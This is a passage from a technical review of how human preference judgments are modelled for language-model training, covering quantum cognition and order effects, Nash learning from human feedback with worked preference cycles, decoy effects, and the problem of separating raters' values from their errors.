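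The evidence doesn't show that people's private probabilities follow quantum rules, because the quantum sampler and the Bayesian sampler also differ in how they turn a private probability into a rating. The Bayesian sampler pulls the ratings of an event and its opposite towards 50% by equal amounts, so the two should add up to 100% on average. In the quantum sampler, the total can exceed 100% because of a rating bias that a classical model could also have. A fairer test would compare the quantum sampler with a version of itself whose interference parameter is zero.

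Huang and Busemeyer later compared the quantum sampler with both classical models. Of the three, the quantum sampler best matched the tendency of more reflective people to make fewer errors, although they also found limitations in it. Both researchers helped create the quantum sampler, so a comparison by researchers with no stake in any of the models would be useful.

Imannezhad and colleagues also gave the election questions to GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. It sometimes rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but never as more likely than each of them alone. Its ratings for an event and its opposite added up almost exactly as probabilities should. The researchers say this pattern fits the early quantum models. But the noise model also rules out the errors that GPT-5 avoided, so the result doesn't favour either theory.

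### A stricter test of non-classical judgment

Asking one question can change the answer to the next, so a test of non-classical judgment has to show an effect that this influence does not explain.

Contextuality-by-default, a theory developed by Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala, provides a formal test. It treats "Clinton, asked first" and "Clinton, asked second" as two separate variables, and does the same for Gore. Clinton's rating rose from 50% to 57%, so if everyone could answer in both positions, at least 7% would have to change their answer about him. At least 8% would have to change their answer about Gore. The data are contextual if every joint distribution of all four variables that fits them requires more changes than these minimums.

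With two yes-or-no questions, this is easy to check. If 7% of people change their answer about Clinton and 8% about Gore, at most 15% can switch between agreement and disagreement, so the two disagreement rates can differ by at most 15 points. Kujala and Dzhafarov proved that data of this kind are contextual exactly when the rates differ by more than the two shifts combined. In the Clinton and Gore poll the rates differ by 0.4 points, so the data are not contextual.

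Kang points out that if the QQ equality holds exactly, the disagreement rates don't differ at all, so the data can't be contextual. The surveys that best support quantum models are therefore among the least likely to show that judgment is non-classical. According to Kang, earlier analyses using this theory also attributed question-order effects to direct influence. Such influence is compatible with the quantum models, in which the first answer changes the state, but it could also have a classical explanation.

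Some specially designed experiments have passed the test. In 2018 Víctor Cervantes and Dzhafarov asked people to match characters from Hans Christian Andersen's *The Snow Queen* with traits that fitted the story. The following year, Irina Basieva, Cervantes, Dzhafarov and Andrei Khrennikov used pairs of everyday choices linked by a rule. In one kind of task, people chose two courses of a meal for someone who wanted one high in calories and the other low.

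Suppose there are three courses and different groups see different pairs. As with the friend and her three restaurants in the first section, no fixed list of choices can follow the rule for every pair. Each person would therefore have to change at least one choice depending on the pair, so direct influence can explain the data only if the percentages shift by at least 100 points in total. If they shift by less, the data are contextual.

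However, under the theory, a direct influence counts only if it changes the overall percentages. A high-calorie starter can prompt a low-calorie main course, and a low-calorie starter a high-calorie one, without changing how many people choose each kind of main course. This is ordinary influence, as in the restaurant example. The experiments show that choices can be contextual in the theory's sense when the task links them tightly enough, but not that judgment is non-classical in the broader sense, which takes into account any direct influence of one answer on the next.

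Kang also ran both tests on a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using the probabilities it gave to yes and no. The model was nearly certain of its answers in 17 of 18 question pairs, and in 7 of 8 when it answered as a survey respondent. Changing the labels for yes and no altered several of the QQ results. No pair was clearly contextual. Kang concludes that researchers should check that a model's answers vary enough before treating its probabilities like human survey results.

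## What does Nash learning from human feedback change?

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference function and trains a language model toward a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. (A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.) The method can therefore handle preference cycles, but it doesn't address the effects of decoys or question order. Unlike context models and quantum models, it isn't meant to describe more accurately how people judge.

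### From votes to a game

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) begin by training a preference function, which takes a prompt and two answers and gives the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. A developer can start with a language model that already answers questions like "which of these is better?" and fine-tune it on human votes.

The next step is to define a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, and each policy produces an answer. The first player's payoff is the chance that its answer wins, as given by the preference function, and the second player's payoff is one minus that chance. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Because the rules treat the players alike, both can use the same policy at equilibrium, and that policy wins at least half the time against any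 other.

The preference function is most reliable for answers like those in its training data, so Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. With π and π′ for the two policies and μ for the reference model, the first player's payoff becomes

P(π over π′) − τ × KL(π, μ) + τ × KL(π′, μ)

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. With a penalty, there is exactly one equilibrium. It gives each answer a probability in proportion to

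μ(answer) × exp(win rate against the equilibrium policy / τ)

RLHF leads to the same formula, but with a fixed score in place of the win rate. In Nash learning, an answer's value depends on the other answers the model tends to generate.

### One cycle worked through

Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. These shares add up to 220%, more than the 200% that any mixture of consistent rankings allows.

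Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. No answer can win more than half the time against this policy, and here each one wins exactly half. A's chance of winning is 40 percentage points above even against B and 10 below even against C, so 0.4b = 0.1c. For B, the same reasoning gives 0.4a = 0.2c. So c is four times b and a is twice b, and the probabilities are 2/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 4/7 for C.

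C gets the largest share even though it beats A only narrowly and loses clearly to B. A policy that used A more often would lose to a rival that always gave C, and one that used C more often would lose to a rival that always gave B. B is risky because A beats it so easily.

Bradley–Terry ranks A first. If people compare every pair equally often, A wins 65% of its votes on average, C 45% and B 40%. The fitted scores are about 0.55 for A, 0 for C and −0.14 for B. These scores imply that A beats C 63% of the time, but C actually beats A 60% of the time. RLHF with no penalty would always output A.

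Which option Bradley–Terry ranks first also depends on which pairs people compare. A still comes first if nobody compares A with C, but B comes first if nobody compares A with B, and C comes first if nobody compares B with C. Munos and colleagues argue that a preference function is less sensitive to this because it estimates each pair separately, though the sensitivity disappears completely only with unlimited data on every pair. If a preference function has no votes on A and C, its estimate for that pair has to come from similar pairs.

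The penalty changes the equilibrium substantially. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium is 43% A, 15% B and 42% C. With a much stronger penalty, the probabilities are nearly equal and fall in the Bradley–Terry order of A, C, B.

### An old solution to voting cycles

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists. It shows that in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a best mixed strategy, even if the opponent knows the mixture. If the rules are the same for both players, this strategy wins at least half the time.

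Voting theorists later applied the idea to elections in which the majorities form a cycle. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces the solution to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. It is also called a maximal lottery because it picks the winner at random with carefully chosen odds.

Computer scientists met the same problem in dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. In 2015 Dudík and colleagues used the term "von Neumann winner" for the mixture that no option beats. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits Yuanhao Wang and colleagues with first bringing this goal to learning from human feedback. Munos and colleagues then added the penalty and an algorithm that suits language models.

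### How training reaches the equilibrium

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, improves the policy in small steps. Each step starts by blending the current policy with the reference model to make an opponent, which gives each answer a probability in proportion to

π(answer)^(1 − ητ) × μ(answer)^(ητ)

where η is the learning rate. The new policy then gives each answer a probability in proportion to

opponent(answer) × exp(η × chance that the answer beats the opponent)

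Suppose training on the worked cycle starts from equal probabilities, with η = 1 and τ = 0.1. A beats the opponent 60% of the time, C 47% and B 43%, so the first step gives 37% A, 31% B and 32% C. The second gives 40% A, 29% B and 31% C. Early training favours A, as Bradley–Terry does. But as A becomes more common, C wins more often and B less often. As B becomes rarer, A wins less often because it faces B less. If the learning rate shrinks on the right schedule, the policy settles at 43% A, 15% B and 42% C.

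A simpler algorithm that always plays against the latest policy can circle around the equilibrium without settling, and often only the average of all its past policies converges. Keeping many copies of a large language model to average them would take a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues proved that the latest Nash-MD policy itself converges, with a KL distance from the equilibrium of at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. This guarantee is loose. With τ at 0.1, the bound takes about 80,000 steps to fall to 0.01. The proof also assumes exact updates over a full list of possible answers, which is impossible for a chatbot.

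In practice, the language model writes one answer, the opponent writes another, and the preference function estimates the first answer's chance of winning. Training makes the first answer more likely if that chance, after the penalty, is above 50%, and less likely if it is below.

Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of online posts, with another AI model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. They varied how much of the reference model was mixed into the opponent used in training. With a small share, the judge preferred Nash-MD's summaries to RLHF's 59.8% of the time. It preferred summaries from pure self-play to RLHF's 48.9% of the time, and those from training only against the reference model 14.8% of the time. The 59.8% is the best result from several settings, and they say they did not aim to show that either method is superior. The two methods also learned from different preference models,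 so one may have had better feedback.

### Giving answers directions instead of scores

A preference function that processes two answers together needs 28 evaluations to compare eight answers with one another, while a reward model needs only eight. The general preference model, which Yifan Zhang and colleagues developed, also processes each answer once, but it gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score.

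Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, describe the calculation. Each pair of numbers in the list is a point on a plane. If answer i is at (x, y) and answer j is at (u, v), the log-odds of choosing i over j are

λ × (yu − xv)

where λ is a positive weight that depends on the prompt. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, a property called skew symmetry, so the two probabilities always add up to 100%. With several planes, the model adds up their contributions.

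If each answer is an arrow of length 1, the formula becomes λ times the sine of the angle from j to i, so an answer beats any other that lies less than half a turn behind it. Three arrows spaced evenly around the circle therefore form a cycle, and when λ is 1, each beats the next 70% of the time. If the arrows can differ in length, Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every answer is an arrow (1, score), because the formula then gives the difference between the scores.

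But no fourth answer on the circle can beat all three when they are evenly spaced, because it would have to be less than half a turn ahead of each of them. More planes help, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle for which no other answer can beat every member. This is a serious limitation for chatbots, since a correct answer should be able to beat several wrong ones even if people's preferences among the wrong ones are circular.

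### Changing the game

Huang and colleagues solve this problem by adding an ordinary score to the arrows. The log-odds are then a difference in scores plus a cyclic part, and a large enough score lets one answer beat everything in a cycle. They also change the training so that the first round uses only the scores and later rounds gradually add the cyclic part.

Another variant, *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), trains a model against several opponents at once, usually its own earlier versions, so that it doesn't adapt too closely to any one of them. Wu, Huang and colleagues also try giving each player its own standard of judgment, but their proof of convergence doesn't cover that case.

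In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025), the players move in turn. A Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Without a penalty, the Leader has no reason to randomize. In the worked cycle, it would choose A, which wins 40% of the time against its strongest rival, compared with 30% for C and 10% for B. The Follower would reply with C, and if asked to improve on C, it would offer B. A user who keeps asking therefore sees all three answers in three tries, whereas three random draws from the Nash mixture would include B only 37% of the time.

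*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proposes a method that repeatedly replaces the current answer with a new one, without using an opponent. Each new answer is drawn from the reference model's answers, weighted toward those that people prefer to the current one. The trained policy gives each answer a probability equal to the long-run share of time the process spends on it. The table applies three methods to the worked cycle, with equal reference probabilities, log-odds as the measure of preference and the same penalty strength. The RLHF row uses each answer's average log-odds as its score.

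| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| Nash learning | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 24% | 34% |

Koriyama and Liang proved that the three methods agree exactly when the votes fit Bradley–Terry. When the votes nearly fit, the Nash and Markov policies differ from RLHF by almost the same small correction. The first round of either method is close to RLHF, and the second makes most of the correction. The choice of method therefore matters only to the extent that the votes depart from a score-based model, and in Xing's analysis of Arena votes that departure was small.

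### What the experiments measured

Four of these studies used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The table shows win rates adjusted for answer length. The rows are not comparable because the judges and some of the starting models differ.

| Study | New method | Comparison | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umer and colleagues | 56.5% | 41.9% (Bradley–Terry scores) | GPT-4 Turbo |
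| Wu and colleagues | 57.3% | 56.1% (two-player Nash method) | GPT-5-mini |
| Huang and colleagues | 44.8% | 43.0% (same preferences, ordinary self-play) | GPT-4o mini |
| Pásztor and colleagues | 35.0% (Leader), 44.6% (Follower) | 33.4% (direct preference optimization) | GPT-4 |

Umer and colleagues report the largest gain, but it probably has little to do with cycles. They put each plane of the general preference model's output on its own scale so that no single quality could dominate training. One plane is enough to represent a cycle, but their method scored 44.2% with one plane, and most of the gain came from using three. With an ordinary self-play algorithm, the general preference model did worse than Bradley–Terry (39.5% against 42.6%) and led to longer answers.

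Cycles can't explain the result of Wu and colleagues either. In the experiment in the table, the training votes came from a reward model that gives each answer one score, so the votes for a given prompt could not form a cycle. Playing against several earlier versions may instead have made training more stable. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the gain over the two-player method was larger (52.3% against 48.0%).

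Huang and colleagues also tested preference models directly on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four answers. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, Bradley–Terry scored 70.10%, the best general preference model, which uses arrows alone, scored 70.08%, and their combination of scores and arrows scored 70.95%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the three scored 55.9%, 56.4% and 57.6%. Compared with Bradley–Terry, arrows alone added little or nothing, while the combination added 0.85 points with the larger model and 1.7 with the smaller one.

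Pásztor and colleagues compared the methods more directly. They trained small models on prompts from HelpSteer2 and judged the results with a preference model fitted to that dataset's human labels. Nash-MD beat an RLHF method 60.7% of the time. The Leader tied with Nash-MD, and the Follower beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time, though the Follower had the advantage of seeing a first attempt. The game-based methods were therefore better at satisfying a model of the raters, but the raters themselves may not agree with that model's judgments. In their larger experiment, the Follower was worse than the Leader at following instructions that a program can check (61.9% against 71.7%).

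### What the method leaves in place

The preference function assumes that the chances of A beating B and B beating A add up to 100%, whichever answer appears first on the screen. Suppose A wins 70% of votes when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If both orders are equally common, the function gives 60%, and training treats that as the strength of people's preference. A developer could add screen position as an input, but would still have to decide which order best reflects what people really prefer.

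The function also compares only pairs, so it can't represent cases where a third answer changes the choice between two others. Wu and colleagues define a preference for one answer over a whole group, but their formula extends Bradley–Terry as Luce did, so it keeps the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Finally, the standard method assumes that people's preference between any two answers stays the same while the model trains. An answer's win rate changes only because its opponent changes. The changing weights that Huang and colleagues use don't remove this assumption, since they are a training schedule that ends at a fixed preference function. If people came to dislike a style after seeing it hundreds of times, a developer would need new votes to find out.

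### Is a random mixture a good answer?

Pásztor and colleagues object that a policy which mixes answers at random may be unsuitable where people need consistency. If A, B and C are conflicting pieces of advice, someone who asked the same question twice could get opposite recommendations.

If one answer beats every other, though, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives that answer. Chatbots trained with RLHF also vary their answers, because they usually choose their words partly at random and the penalty preserves some variety. Munos and colleagues see the Nash mixture as an advantage when groups of people disagree. In their example with three groups of nearly equal size, RLHF always gives one answer, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes switches it to another. The Nash mixture gives each of the three answers about a third of the time, and these shares change smoothly with the groups'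 sizes.

A deeper objection is that the equilibrium protects against an imaginary opponent, one who knows the policy and picks the best reply to it. A user asking for help is not such an opponent, and Koriyama and Liang call the method more pessimistic than reward-based training for this reason. The best answer is that developers do face rivals. If a policy is not an equilibrium, another policy would win most votes against it.

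### Majorities, minorities and copies

One attractive property of the equilibrium as a voting rule is that, without a penalty, adding copies of an answer doesn't change the other answers' probabilities. If the dataset in the worked cycle contains three copies of answer C, Bradley–Terry now ranks B first, because B gets three easy wins instead of one. The Nash mixture without a penalty still gives C a total of 4/7, split among the copies. This matters for language models, which often produce several nearly identical answers to a prompt.

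The rule also ignores answers that could never win. In the earlier example with brief, detailed and rambling answers, the Nash policy always gives the brief answer, whether or not the rambling one is in the data. But 40% of raters like the brief answer least, while everyone ranks the detailed one first or second, so many people would consider the detailed answer a better compromise.

The Nash mixture doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size, despite the even split in the example from Munos and colleagues. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the equilibrium without a penalty gives that answer every time. Pásztor and colleagues derive the mixture for three groups whose rankings form a cycle, like the three annotators in an earlier section. If the groups make up 45%, 30% and 25% of the population, their favourite answers appear 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, so the smallest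 group gets its favourite four times as often as the middle one. RLHF without a penalty is not proportional either, since it gives only the top-scoring answer. A developer who wants proportional representation needs to know which votes came from the same people.

Making an answer more popular can even lead the model to give it less often. In the worked cycle, suppose A's share against B rises from 90% to 95% and nothing else changes. B becomes even riskier, so the policy needs less protection against it and can use C more. A's probability falls from 28.6% to 26.7%.

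### Do real votes need it?

The most practical objection is that more flexible preference models barely improve predictions of Chatbot Arena votes. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a general preference model to the votes, which gave each chatbot four numbers in addition to its Bradley–Terry score. Bradley–Terry scores alone had an average prediction error of about 1.05 natural-log units per vote. The general preference model and other flexible models reduced this by at most 0.0002, or about 0.02%. They predicted worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of chatbots that were not compared in the training data.

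A defender of Nash learning can point out that Arena's scores might hide cyclic preferences, because Arena gives each chatbot one score across all prompts, while a preference function compares two answers to the same prompt. Chatbot A might beat B, B beat C and C beat A on one prompt, with the reverse on another, and these cycles would cancel out in the average. This possibility isn't evidence that such cycles are common. Measuring how often they occur would take many votes on every pair among several answers to the same prompt, which ordinary preference datasets seldom contain.

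## What would each approach learn from the same judgments?

The differences between these approaches are easier to see when they all learn from the same votes. The three data sets below are invented. In each, the developer has enough votes that sampling error doesn't matter and, except where noted, trains without a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

### Display order

Raters compare answers A and B. When A appears first, 62% choose it, and when it appears second, 48% do. If both orders are equally common, A gets 55% of the votes. Bradley–Terry stores this as a score lead of 0.20 for A, and a preference function stores it as a 55% probability that A is preferred. Neither records the order, and both trained systems always give A.

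Adding one parameter for presentation order accounts for the shift. In this model, the log-odds of choosing A equal A's lead over the other answer plus an order term when A comes first, and the lead minus the order term when A comes second. The observed log-odds are 0.49 and −0.08, so the lead is 0.20 and the order term is 0.28. Position therefore affects these votes more than the difference between the answers does.

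The system still gives A, so the order term has made no difference so far. The term would matter if the two orders weren't equally common. If A appeared second in nine out of ten comparisons, it would win only 49.4% of the votes, and both methods would switch to B. A developer who fitted the order term would still find a lead of 0.20 for A.

Large order effects also shrink the score gaps, even when the orders are balanced. Suppose A's lead is 1 and the order term is 2. A then wins 95% of the votes when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.45 under Bradley–Terry.

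A quantum model can match the original votes too. Suppose raters ask themselves whether the first answer is good enough, choose it if it is, and otherwise choose the second. If a rater's state is 38° from the yes-axis for A and 44° from the yes-axis for B, the model predicts that A gets 62% of the votes when shown first and 48% when shown second. A classical model in which 62% of raters find A good enough and 52% find B good enough predicts the same percentages. The angle between the two yes-axes produces order effects in quantum models, but it doesn't affect these predictions because each rater answers only one question.

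We can't tell from votes like these whether a quantum model is needed. Order effects can also have classical causes, so *Quantum-Like Spatial Decision Dynamics* (2026), which models how people find their way using landmarks and maps, proposes a stricter standard: a single constrained quantum model must predict a whole family of order effects better than classical models do.

To apply that standard to chatbot answers, a developer could ask raters whether an answer is accurate, clear and safe, putting the questions in all six possible orders. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible patterns of answers, so each order gives seven independent percentages, or 42 in total. The simplest quantum model has only three angles to fit them. The developer could fit quantum and classical models to four of the orders and compare their predictions for the other two.

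### A decoy

In the second data set, raters choose A and B equally often when they see only those two. When they also see a decoy, D, they choose A 60% of the time, B 35% and D 5%.

No random utility model fits, because adding D raised A's share. The formula given earlier gives the ranking D, A, B a probability of −10%. If both kinds of screen receive the same number of votes, the best-fitting random utility model gives A a 55% share on each.

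Luce's rule, which extends Bradley–Terry to larger sets, doesn't fit either. With equal numbers of votes from each screen, its best fit gives A a lead of 0.26 over B, so the trained system always outputs A. The lead shrinks if fewer of the votes come from screens that include D, but it never reaches zero. Without a drift penalty, even a few screens with a decoy are enough to break the tie.

A model with context-dependent utility fits the judgments exactly. A and B each have a base value of 0, D has a base value of −1.95, and D's presence adds 0.54 to A. But A then has two utilities, and the developer has to choose which one to train on. With D absent, A and B tie, so training gives no reason to change how often the trained model uses each. With D present, A always scores higher than B. A user who reads a single answer is in neither situation, so the exact fit doesn't settle which utility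 is right.

In Nash learning, the preference function doesn't use the votes from the three-answer screen. Suppose that in pairs, raters prefer A to D 95% of the time and B to D 85% of the time. The decoy then has no influence, and every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium because no rival policy beats it more than half the time. Adding a drift penalty leaves only one equilibrium. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and the penalty strength τ is 0.1, that equilibrium is 49.8% A, 49.3% B and 0.9% D.

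Even when Bradley–Terry is trained only on these pairs, D affects its scores. A scores about 0.17 higher than B because A beats D more often than B does, so the trained system always gives A.

Nash learning avoids the decoy effect here only because of how the developer collected the votes. If raters ranked all three answers on one screen and the developer split each ranking into pairs, A would rank above B in 60–65% of the A–B pairs. The preference function would then include the decoy's effect, and Nash learning would always give A.

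### A difference that raters miss

The third data set uses the log-odds from Xing's example of limited attention, with ε set to 0.3. The true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. A wins 57% of its votes against each of the others, and B wins 82% of its votes against C, because raters see the difference between B and C more clearly.

Bradley–Terry ranks B first, as derived earlier, so RLHF always gives B. Nash learning always gives A, because A beats both of its rivals. A mixture of consistent rankings could reproduce these votes, since the three shares in the triangle condition add up to only 182%. A developer who checked whether a random utility model fits would therefore not detect a problem.

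The drift penalty can undo Nash learning's advantage. With equal starting probabilities and τ at 0.1, the equilibrium is 56% A, 35% B and 9% C. If τ is above about 0.4, B becomes the most common answer because a strong penalty keeps the opponent close to the starting model. The opponent then still gives C often, and B beats C much more reliably than A does.

Nash learning finds the best answer in this example because the majority is right about every pair. If B also had a confident tone that added 0.5 to its log-odds against either rival, the log-odds of choosing A over B would fall from 0.3 to −0.2, and A would win only 45% of those votes. B would then beat both A and C, so Nash learning would always give B, as Bradley–Terry does.

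This majority is wrong because raters are inattentive. A is better than B by one point, but raters' attention to that difference is only 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to A's log-odds, and B's tone outweighs it. If their attention were 1, A would win 62% of the votes despite B's tone. A would win a majority at any attention above 0.5.

Xing makes the same distinction in a footnote. A method such as Nash learning can estimate the observed preferences without forcing them into scores, but those preferences may not reflect what raters would value after careful thought. A quantum model fitted to the same votes would reproduce the same error, because it would correctly predict that 45% of raters choose A.

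### From predicting votes to choosing an answer

The table compares what each approach can represent and what it gives a developer to optimise.

| Approach | Display order | Decoy that raises another option's share | Preference cycle | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Only with an added order term | No | No | Yes: a higher score |
| Random utility | Only if each position counts as a separate option | No | Yes, within the triangle condition | Partly: average utility, which votes on pairs may not reveal |
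| Context-dependent utility | Yes, if the context includes position | Yes | Yes, with separate terms for each pair | Only once the developer picks a context |
| Quantum model | Yes | Only with an added assumption about how the decoy changes the state | Yes, if each pair counts as a separate question | No |
| Nash learning | No, it averages the orders | No | Yes | Yes: a policy that no rival beats more than half the time |

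Zeng and colleagues note that developers estimate the RLHF target from samples because there are too many possible prompts and answers to compute it exactly.

Developers can train large models toward the Nash target too. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible source of instability in simple self-play, adds a stabilising step, and applies the method to language models.

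A quantum model predicts answers but does not by itself determine what to optimise. In the first example, it predicts 62% for one order and 48% for the other. The developer can't use it to work out which figure is the real preference, and in the usual interpretation there may be no real preference, because answering helps to create the opinion. The developer could average the two predictions and pass the result to Nash learning, but that would be the same 55% as before. The quantum model would be useful only if it predicted votes on new answers, or in new orders, better than a simpler model.

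### Learners that take order into account

As of December 2026, no published reward model seems to be built on quantum cognition. Khrennikov proposes using quantum and quantum-like models to address the differences between human and artificial intelligence. *A Quantum-Inspired Framework for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) applies the mathematics to personal preferences, but demonstrates it only on a small simulated data set. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026), which proposes a quantum-inspired design for language models, says that most earlier models of this kind either describe existing data using hand-picked operations or are small demonstrations.

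The closest thing to a working learner comes from quantum machine learning. In *An inductive bias from quantum mechanics*, Gili, Alonso and Schuld (2023) trained a simulated quantum circuit to reproduce answers to surveys. The circuit represents each question as a measurement with adjustable settings, and changing the order of the questions changes only the order of the measurements. Because it reuses the same measurements in every order, it can learn from some orders and predict the rest. A learner that treated each order separately would need data on all of them, which for five questions means 120 orders.

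The team used synthetic survey data. In one set, a simple rule moves each politician's rating toward the previous one's, much as in the Clinton and Gore poll. Measurements commute if they give the same results in either order. On two-question surveys of this kind, the circuit learned measurements that commute when the data contained no order effect, and measurements further from commuting when order effects were stronger. In a second set, where the order effects were very small, their strength made no clear difference.

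Gili and colleagues also report weak generalisation to question orders left out of training. With three questions, they trained the circuit on up to five of the six orders. Its error on the remaining orders fell during training but stayed well above its error on the training orders. They do not claim that the circuit learns better than a classical model, and the first data set would be a poor basis for that claim because an ordinary Markov model generated it.

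Models this small don't need quantum hardware. Widdows, Rani and Pothos (2023), in *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making*, ran models of order effects on an 11-qubit quantum computer, but say that a modest classical computer can simulate all of them. They also warn that the number of possible interference terms grows exponentially as a model includes more events. A reward model would have to cover an enormous range of answers, so it would need some way to limit the number of terms.

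Research on document search is closer to a chatbot rater's work, because people judge passages of text in both. *A Survey of Quantum Theory Inspired Approaches to Information Retrieval* (Uprety, Gkoumas and Song, 2020) reports that researchers have applied quantum mathematics to search since 2004, and that many studies have found order effects in judgments of relevance.

Uprety, Dehdashti and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Dynamic Interactions Between Relevance Dimensions*, asked 300 people about search results for three queries. Everyone first said whether a result was on topic. After that, one group judged whether it was easy to understand and then whether it was reliable, while the other group answered those two questions in reverse order.

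For the first query, 46% of people called the result both on topic and reliable when the reliability question came right after the topic question, and 38% did when a question about understanding came between them. The differences, which would suggest an order effect, were not statistically significant for any of the three queries. The team suspects that some people thought about whether they understood the text before being asked.

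The paper's main argument that the data are quantum relies on the discrete Wigner function, in which negative values count as a sign of quantum behaviour. But the version it uses depends only on the share of people who judged the result to be on topic. It gives a negative value for any share except 0%, 50% and 100%, so almost any yes-or-no poll would count as quantum by this test.

The model also makes a prediction that fails. Like other two-dimensional quantum models, it requires two shares to add up to 100%: the share calling a result reliable among those who found it easy to understand, and the share calling it reliable among those who didn't. For the second query, the shares were 83% and 53%, which add up to 136%.

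A follow-up study, *Quantum-like Structure in Multidimensional Relevance Judgements* (Uprety, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020), asked 335 people whether they agreed with both of two statements about a result, or with at least one. Under classical probability, the shares of people agreeing with "both" and with "at least one" should add up to the same total as the shares agreeing with each statement separately. For the statements "easy to understand" and "reliable", the two totals for the third query differed by only 2 percentage points, but the quantum model predicted a difference of 62 points in the opposite direction. The quantum model did better on some other combinations, though only about 40 people answered each version of the question.

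Uprety and colleagues also report that the quantum model predicted reliability judgments more accurately than Bayes' rule for two of the queries. They dropped the third because too few people gave some of the answers. But they set one of the model's angles using some of the judgments it then predicted, so part of the match was guaranteed.

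## Should a system learn context effects, correct them or prevent them?

Even if a reward model predicted every vote correctly, the developer would still have to decide how to handle context effects. Suppose adding a bad answer to the screen makes raters favour answer A. The developer could build this shift into the model, remove it from the votes afterwards, or collect votes in a way that avoids it. The right choice depends partly on whether the shift is a mistake, which the developer often can't determine from votes alone.

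### Good reasons that look like errors

In the 1990s the economist Amartya Sen described sensible choices that depend on the menu. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, because it would be rude to take the last one. If the basket held two apples, she would take one. In another example, you would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but if he offered a choice of tea or cocaine, you would go home, because you would learn something about him from the offer.

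The polite guest's choice and the decoy effect both violate regularity. A second apple makes the guest more likely to take the first, just as a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. A statistical test for decoy effects would therefore also detect choices made out of politeness.

Raters can have good reasons to judge an answer differently depending on the answers beside it. Suppose one chatbot answer recommends a painkiller, and the answer beside it warns that the drug is dangerous with alcohol. The warning makes the first answer look worse because the rater has learned something true about it. By contrast, a clumsy third answer could make the first one look elegant without teaching her anything about it.

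We could make the dinner guest's choices consistent by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when there is another" as different options. But we could explain away any context effect this way, for example by treating "answer A beside a decoy" and "answer A alone" as different options, so somebody still has to decide which differences matter.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious rule: option x counts as better for a person than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a rater picks B when she sees only A and B, picks A when a decoy is also present, and never picks the decoy. A and B then both rank above the decoy, but neither ranks above the other. Because the rule never overrules a choice, it often gives no ranking.

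Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, in which an analyst sets aside choices that people made under suspect conditions. One of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. The visitors step out by mistake, so their choice is not evidence that they want to be hit. If a developer had similar evidence that the decoy misled the rater, she could ignore the choice from the three-answer screen, and B would rank above A.

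According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, an advantage of the basic rule is that it needs no assumptions about people's underlying objectives, which may be impossible to verify. Refining the rule gives up some of that advantage, because someone has to judge which conditions are suspect.

### Behaviour does not separate values from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why such judgments are unavoidable. It models a person as a reward function, which contains everything the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour.

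Take a rater who always picks the more flattering of two answers. Each row of this table explains all of her votes:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Flattery | She picks the answer she values more |
| Accuracy | She mistakes flattery for accuracy |
| Nothing | She picks flattering answers by reflex |
| Bluntness | She always picks the answer she values less |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any values, there is a possible planner that ignores them and produces exactly the observed behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer doesn't help. Their proof goes further than Xing's result that votes can't separate value from attention, because it covers every kind of behaviour.

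The explanations in the last two rows of the table seem silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. "She values doing exactly what she does" and "she values nothing and acts by reflex" each need only that description and a short extra instruction, so both are about as simple as an explanation can be.

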